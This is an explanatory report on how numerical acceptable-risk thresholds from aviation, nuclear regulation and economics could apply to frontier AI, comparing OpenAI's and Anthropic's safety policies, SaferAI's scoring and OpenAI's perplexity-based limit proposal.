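# Numerical acceptable-risk thresholds for frontier AI and their effect on safety work

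## What is a numerical acceptable-risk threshold?

A numerical acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that an activity may carry before the people responsible must stop it or make it safer. Regulators of nuclear power, civil aviation and shipping use such thresholds, and aviation has done so since the early 1980s. The practice is much newer for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or in some other way. At the time, Koessler and colleagues knew of no company that had set a clear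 limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

Other names for a numerical acceptable-risk threshold include risk limit, tolerability limit and risk tolerance. It is usually called a "target" when it is a goal to meet.

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. It prefers this definition to the broader one in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

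A limit on risk therefore has to mention both likelihood and severity. "One in a million" limits nothing until somebody adds which harm, over what period or amount of activity, and to whom. In symbols, a simple risk threshold has the form

P(harm of severity *s* or worse during period *t*) ≤ *p*

and whoever sets it must choose *s* and *t* as well as *p*. It is tempting to multiply likelihood by severity and limit the product, but this hides a good deal. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths, and few people would treat them as the same risk. Regulators who set limits on deaths more often use several pairs of numbers, with a lower permitted frequency for larger accidents.

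### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion for AI, and people often mix them up.

A **risk threshold** is a limit on the estimated likelihood of a harm of a specified severity. Under an illustrative threshold in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an AI system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more per year. The paper does not defend this figure as the right level.

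A **capability threshold** is a level of model capability used as a proxy for the risk the model poses. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold it back.

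A **compute threshold** is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) as possible sources of "systemic risk" and gives their providers extra duties.

Thresholds for training compute, capabilities and risk differ in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track harm. Training compute is easy to count, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Capabilities are harder to measure but track harm more closely. Two models with the same capabilities can still pose quite different risks, because the danger also depends on how many malicious people can access the model and how well society has prepared. Risk is what people care about, but Koessler and colleagues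 consider estimates of it still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds for the sake of principle, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

A risk model connects a risk threshold to a capability threshold. It describes step by step how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability for each step. As an invented example, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Suppose a new AI model would double each group's chance, raising the yearly chance to about 2%. If the developer's risk threshold allows an increase of half a percentage point, the model exceeds it. The developer can also work backwards from the risk threshold. An increase of half a point corresponds to an AI model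 that raises each group's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The developer would then try to define a capability threshold by the test results expected of a model that gives about that much help.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, here the one percentage point on top of a world without the model. The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its model only with models already available, ten successive releases could each add a tenth of a point, and the total would rise by a full point although each release's marginal risk looked small.

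Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If safeguards on the invented model removed nine-tenths of the help it gives, the yearly chance would fall from about 2% to about 1.1%. The model would then add only about 0.1 percentage points, which is under the half-point limit. Any estimate of residual risk therefore depends on an estimate of how well the safeguards work.

### Two established numbers

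The best-known number in aviation comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Its rules require that any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner be "extremely improbable". In FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance for manufacturers, the agency turns that phrase into an average probability on the order of one in a billion, or less, per flight-hour. Less severe failures may happen more often:

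| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight-hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million or less |
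| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion or less |

The limit in the last row applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aeroplane can fail in many ways. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, a single catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would occur about once a century. With a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, one of them would occur about once a year. Because the limit is worded as "on the order of", the FAA can accept a calculated value up to three times the stated figure.

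The FAA does not judge a design by the number alone. Manufacturers may show compliance by other means, and the FAA treats meeting the figures as some evidence in a design's favour, though not necessarily enough. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA does not assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance staff, because it does not consider this feasible at present. It also does not apply the numerical scheme to certain evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the aviation number for AI, since much of the concern about frontier models is about deliberate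 misuse.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, uses a different unit. The basic figures in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft released for public consultation in July 2026, are for one person's risk of death in a year. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 and the lower figure is the same as for the public. Koessler and colleagues report the two figures for the public from the previous edition "per plant-year", which would make them limits on the risk from a plant, but ONR's wording applies them to the risk an individual bears.

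A limit on individual risk does not limit the size of an accident, because a single event can kill hundreds of people even if the risk to each person is small. ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths from radiation, with an upper line of 1 in 100,000 a year for a site and a lower line of 1 in 10 million. This measure is the closer parallel for frontier AI, where most proposals are about mass harm. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative ceiling for an AI system that is a hundred times lower than ONR's upper line for a site, for an event at least ten times as deadly.

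### The three zones

The two UK lines divide risk into three zones. ONR takes them from an older British framework called the Tolerability of Risk.

A risk above the upper line is **unacceptable**, but the plant does not necessarily have to shut immediately. An old installation may exceed the line because it was designed to earlier standards or has deteriorated. ONR says such a plant may continue operating only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as fast as is reasonably practicable. Failing that, they should consider shutting the facility or curtailing the activity.

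A risk between the lines is **tolerable if ALARP** ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The operator must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, so a measure that costs only slightly more than its benefit is still required. If two plants in this zone have the same calculated risk, one may still have to reduce its risk further because it has a cheap improvement left to make.

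Below the lower line, the risk is **broadly acceptable**. ONR would not normally focus on it if the estimate is credible, but the operator's legal duty to reduce risk does not end at any numerical level. The 2026 draft renames the lower line from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level", and the "numerical targets" to "risk indicators". ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that the lines are meant to direct inspectors' attention and are not targets for operators.

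The numbers have no legal force. In guidance, ONR described the earlier accident targets as similar to reference levels, which came from arguments at public inquiries and UK policy statements about acceptable risk. The numbers may change again, because ONR intends to update its framework once a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported.

A single-threshold scheme, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, has no middle zone between systems over the limit and systems under it. Any duty to keep improving a system that is under the limit has to come from a separate requirement.

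### Safety cases and periodic reviews

Someone has to show that a system meets a threshold, and in several industries they do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (for instance, that risk is below a certain threshold), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a list of the developer's tests is not a safety case without an explanation of why the results are enough.

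A periodic review reassesses a system's safety at set intervals. British nuclear operators must arrange these reviews as a condition of their licence, and the regulator, ONR, expects them to cover the plant, the safety analysis, the organisation's management and culture, and lessons from incidents elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's recurring risk report, in which the company states and defends its view of the overall risk from its models.

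Numerical thresholds raise two questions for frontier AI. The first is whether anyone can set such a threshold and then check that a system meets it. Aviation regulators could draw on empirical data and well-understood types of mechanical failure. The Frontier Model Forum says the same exercise is harder for AI, partly because historical data is lacking and entirely new kinds of failure are possible. The second question is what happens to safety work after assessors judge a risk to be below the threshold. Developers may keep looking for improvements and reviewers may keep finding problems, or each review may repeat the last and the system may get no safer.

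## Which AI laws and company policies contain numbers, and what do the numbers limit?

AI companies' safety policies contain many numbers, but hardly any are probabilities of harm. The numbers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies describe how bad a harm must be before the policy covers it, or how capable a model must be before the company adds safeguards. Neither policy states how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped. The Californian and European rules that apply to these companies largely let them decide what level of risk is acceptable.

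Most of the numbers are in three company documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The third document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*.

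| Kind of number | Examples | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, with no probability | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*); more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident (OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*) | Decides which harms the policy covers |
| Test score | Pass marks that OpenAI fixes before testing but does not give in its framework; a text-prediction score called perplexity, with no limit chosen yet (OpenAI, proposal) | Warns that a model may have reached a capability threshold |
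| Capability or compute | AI progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI); a doubled rate of AI progress (Anthropic); 10²⁵ operations of training compute (EU AI Act) | Triggers safeguards or legal duties |
| Probability of harm | None | |

### How bad a harm must be

OpenAI uses two definitions of a very bad outcome. Under its Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would count only under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, because it wrote one document to describe its own practice and the other to meet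 legal requirements.

These definitions give the severity part of a risk threshold but no time period or maximum probability. A risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count under the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI does not put a number on "material". A reader can't tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 50 people would count, let alone whether OpenAI would accept it.

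Anthropic does not put a number on severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It says it uses the phrase in its plain meaning and covers statutory definitions with specific thresholds, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. It comes closest to a severity figure for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

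### How capable a model must be

Both companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and most of these contain no number. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create a new route. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices with basic technical training "meaningful" help in making a known biological threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, and OpenAI decides how much help is meaningful.

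On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might be this capable, and it reached its firmer view after more tests. A threshold written in words can therefore lead to a decision, although an outsider would struggle to say how many systems count as "many".

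In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing thresholds.

The companies use numbers when they try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI treats a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The speed-up has to last for several months. OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

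Anthropic also has two ways for a model to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. Anthropic defines doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, "effective" compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so a doubled rate means growth of about 81-fold in one year. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the pace it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

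OpenAI's threshold is thus five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's is twice a baseline that may have risen since then. Both companies fear that rapid progress would outrun their safeguards, but neither ties its figure to a probability of harm. If AI progress tripled in speed, Anthropic's threshold could be met while OpenAI's lagging indicator stayed below its own. That would not show that one company had accepted more risk than the other, because nobody has worked out the probability of catastrophe at either twofold or fivefold acceleration.

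### What the test scores decide

Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, it runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are performance levels chosen in advance that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which decides how to respond to the scores. The group considers how sound the tests are and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

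OpenAI has a reason not to treat scores as firm limits. It regards the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools or prompting methods. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This is a kind of safety margin, but it is not quantified.

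OpenAI may use more numerical limits internally than it publishes. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company says it decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. That level could well be a number, such as the share of harmful requests a filter must block, but it would limit only the failure rate of that one safeguard. Estimating the probability of a mass-casualty attack from that rate would still require a risk model covering the other steps that lead to an attack.

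### The words that stand where a probability would go

OpenAI's test for deploying a High model is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with oversight from a board committee. The Frontier Governance Framework similarly requires residual risk to be within "acceptable levels".

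In the same document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. But it has published no maximum acceptable risk to compare its estimates with.

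OpenAI's more recent statements use the same kind of language. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an aspiration the company was building towards and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By mid-November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That paper says the company asks at each stage, from training to public release, whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A safety case needs an objective to argue for, and two competent reviewers could interpret "sufficient" very differently.

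For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. In a hypothetical case, a model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 1.1% after safeguards. This can be accurately described as a 10% relative increase or as one extra attack per thousand years on average, and readers could disagree about whether it is significant.

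Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Its recurring risk reports must also give its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Unlike a fixed ceiling, this test could allow a larger risk for a model with larger expected benefits.

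The level of risk a company accepts can also depend on its competitors. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, also without giving a number. It dropped that promise because it thinks overall risk depends on several developers.

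### What the law leaves to developers

The Seoul commitments of 2024 let companies choose what kind of threshold to set, and the laws that followed have preserved much of that freedom. These laws cover models based on compute and harms based on severity, but they largely leave developers to decide how much risk is too much.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to avoid numbers. The maximum fine is the same either way, but the state could more easily challenge a promise to keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event below 1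 in 10,000 than a promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels."

In the EU, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. In response, OpenAI wrote three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines the tiers by what a model can do, and says its cyber tiers also include risk estimates. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it is still in the early stages of developing a method.

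Under these rules, OpenAI has to reassess a model covered by the EU Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risk has been materially undermined, for example after a serious incident. Every six months it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

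### How SaferAI scored developers on risk tolerance

The most systematic comparison of company policies comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI developers' risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, the assessors provided a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

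All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which SaferAI wants them to express as a probability and a severity of harm. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, whether quantitative or qualitative. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk tolerance.

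Under the benchmark, a company should also apply its risk tolerance by pairing a measurable sign of danger, such as a test result, with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model reaches the danger level, the safeguards must meet that standard. The company should use a risk model to explain why this pairing keeps the residual risk below the tolerance. If the company cannot meet the safeguard standard, it should pause.

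Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for putting the tolerance in writing. Without a written tolerance, a company still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that level. Writing it down also lets people see when the company lowers its standards.

The assessors rated what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and looked for the presence of commitments more than for their quality. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company that deliberately prefers capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for most decisions, will score badly on a criterion that requires a probability. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite. The finding on risk tolerance is less outdated than the ranking, since the "strong argument" standard still contains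 no probability.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in a post eight days later. They argued for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

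A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions bring *L* down. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then e^(−*L*) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The middle column below applies this formula to the values in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

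| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities expected, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly arrive when models get better at prediction, so a limit on prediction could hold back dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. The limit would also work however much of the research AI had taken over. In comments collected by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, pointed out that perplexity also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects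 improvements in algorithms.

The measure has serious weaknesses, four of which Pachocki himself lists in passages quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses gains made after the initial training on text, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, but OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. If so, limits set at equal intervals would allow ever larger leaps.

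Perplexity misses some capability gains, which is probably the biggest problem with using it for a safety limit. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on OpenAI's graph, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score could have let GPT-5.2 through. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but it has not said which ones or how much weight they would carry.

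Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Greek outlet Infocom, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It adds that outsiders cannot verify the published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

OpenAI says developers should be able to go past the first limit only once they meet criteria for monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. SaferAI's benchmark similarly pairs a danger level with a safeguard standard, but SaferAI would also want a risk model to show that the pair keeps the probability of harm below a stated maximum. OpenAI has not proposed a maximum probability, and Pachocki says it was not obvious in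 advance which abilities would appear at which score.

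## How could an acceptable level of risk be chosen for frontier AI?

Regulators and economists have several methods for choosing an acceptable level of risk, which give very different answers for an AI disaster that kills everyone. Under one economic model, an extinction risk of more than 1% a year would be acceptable if AI made people richer fast enough. A Dutch rule for nuclear accidents, extended to the whole human population, would permit less than 1 in 10²². The gap comes mostly from value judgements, such as whether benefits count and whether one huge disaster is worse than many small ones, so better measurements of AI risk would not close it.

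Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries mainly look at the risks people accept in daily life, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, and many now use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British regulators of dangerous cargo treated a yearly probability of 1 in a million as acceptable, while the Swiss environment office set the acceptable level for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer borrowing a limit could choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

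### Comparison with the risks people already face

US nuclear regulators set their safety goals by comparing reactors with other dangers. In NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Hossein Nourbakhsh explains that Congress had asked for "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Regulators at first relied on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents, and they had no method for working out how much risk remained until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals, and it drafted a trial set the following year.

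The committee compared the risk from a nuclear plant with the other risks its neighbours faced and with the risk from coal, the main competing source of electricity. It used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the low end of the coal estimate, and a goal of fewer than two.

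NRC kept the comparison with other risks in its final goals of 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, the accident goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year, the figure usually quoted. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety targets, the absolute figures still in use are based on US death rates from the 1980s. The goals influenced how NRC judged later upgrades to existing plants, but they were never a regulation.

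An AI version of the accident goal would limit each person's risk of death from AI to 5 in 10 million a year. Suppose the hazard is a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. Everyone dies in the same event, so each person's risk equals the probability of the event, and the goal would permit a probability of 1 in 2 million a year. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 4,000 a year.

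This is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, and in one year everybody would.

The NRC's accident goal covers people within a mile of the plant. If 1,000 people live there, it permits 0.0005 expected deaths a year, or one every 2,000 years. The AI version gives each person the same protection, but 8 million times as many people are exposed, so it permits 8 million times as many expected deaths.

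The choice of background risk is also open to dispute. Drivers accept a risk of crashing to make a journey they want, whereas most people have no say in whether a company trains a more capable model. And a catastrophe that kills everyone is a different kind of loss from ordinary accidents, which leave society intact. Comparing AI with other causes of human extinction might be fairer, but estimates of those risks are very uncertain too.

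### Stricter limits for larger disasters

Some regulators limit the probability of an accident according to how many people it would kill. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe is

P(10 × *N* deaths in a year) ≤ 10⁻⁵ / *N*²

An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The rule divides by the square of the number of deaths, so each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. If each tenfold rise cut it only tenfold, expected deaths at the limit would stay at 0.0001 a year for every size of accident. The larger cut adds an aversion to large accidents.

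For 8 billion deaths, *N* is 800 million, and the Dutch limit falls to about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year. Dividing by *N* instead of *N*² gives about 1 in 80 trillion, which is still 40 million times stricter than the limit of 1 in 2 million from the US accident goal. Dutch regulators wrote the curve for reactors and presumably never meant it to cover events this large. No test or operating record could show that an AI system meets either version of the Dutch limit. Whether anyone could check a more modest limit is a separate question.

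The American committee proposed a much weaker aversion in 1980, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient works as an exponent on the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. The death of all 8 billion people would count about 100 times as heavily as the same number of separate deaths, compared with 800 million times under the Dutch rule.

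There is a reasonable case for giving deaths in very large disasters some extra weight. A disaster that kills a large part of a population also destroys the institutions that would help the survivors, and after extinction nobody is left to recover or learn from the mistake. The objection is that every death matters equally, so a regulator who concentrates on huge accidents may neglect smaller ones that kill more people in total. This objection is weaker for extinction, which also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

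### What a safeguard is worth

Another method is to keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than it is worth. The American committee tentatively proposed spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death. If an AI safeguard lowered the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in a million, it would avert 8,000 expected deaths a year. At $5 million per death, this would justify spending up to $40 billion a year on the safeguard, in 1980 prices. The British ALARP rule would require spending even more.

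So even a conventional value on life can justify very large spending against a very small risk of extinction. But the cost test sets no upper limit on risk. If a model carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and nobody had an affordable way to reduce it, a developer could pass the test without doing anything. The upper limit in the British nuclear scheme prevents this. The cost test also requires estimating how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

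Maritime regulators have used costs and benefits to choose the limit itself. They calculated aviation's deaths per dollar of company revenue, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Suppose the ratio were one death per $1 billion. An AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion would then be allowed to cause 50 expected deaths a year, which corresponds to an annual extinction risk of 1 in 160 million. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue misses many of AI's possible benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. The company's allowance would also grow with its sales, even if its products became no more useful to society.

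### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has gone furthest in weighing AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it. In his simplest model, society should continue as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

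where δ is the yearly extinction risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, since they have more to lose from death and less to gain from extra money. Eventually the risk is no longer worth taking.

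How quickly *v* rises depends on people's attitude to risk. With "log utility", each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With a higher coefficient of risk aversion, extra consumption matters less and less, and well-being approaches a ceiling that even infinite wealth cannot exceed. Jones found very different answers for a yearly risk of 1%:

| Attitude to risk | How long to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
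|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (coefficient 1) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Coefficient 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| Coefficient 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop at once in all three cases. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

Dividing *g* by *v* turns his condition into a risk threshold. With growth of 10% and *v* at 6, the highest acceptable risk today is about 1.7% a year, whatever people's attitude to risk. Once consumption has doubled, the threshold depends on that attitude, falling to about 1.5% with log utility, 0.8% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and 0.4% with a coefficient of 3. If AI added only 1 percentage point to growth, today's threshold would be about 0.17%.

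| Method | Highest yearly probability of an event that kills 8 billion people | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's condition, with 10% growth | 1.7% | 133 million |
| US nuclear goal for accidents | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| Dutch starting point, with expected deaths held constant | 1 in 80 trillion | 0.0001 |
| Full Dutch rule | 1 in 6 × 10²² | About 1 in 8 trillion |

Jones's high figure depends on strong assumptions. He assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Population size and future generations do not affect the result in his simple model, because future people gain from growth in the same proportion as they lose from extinction. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer version of the technology. A forum post that extends it, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considers pauses, and in the corrected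 code that its author released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

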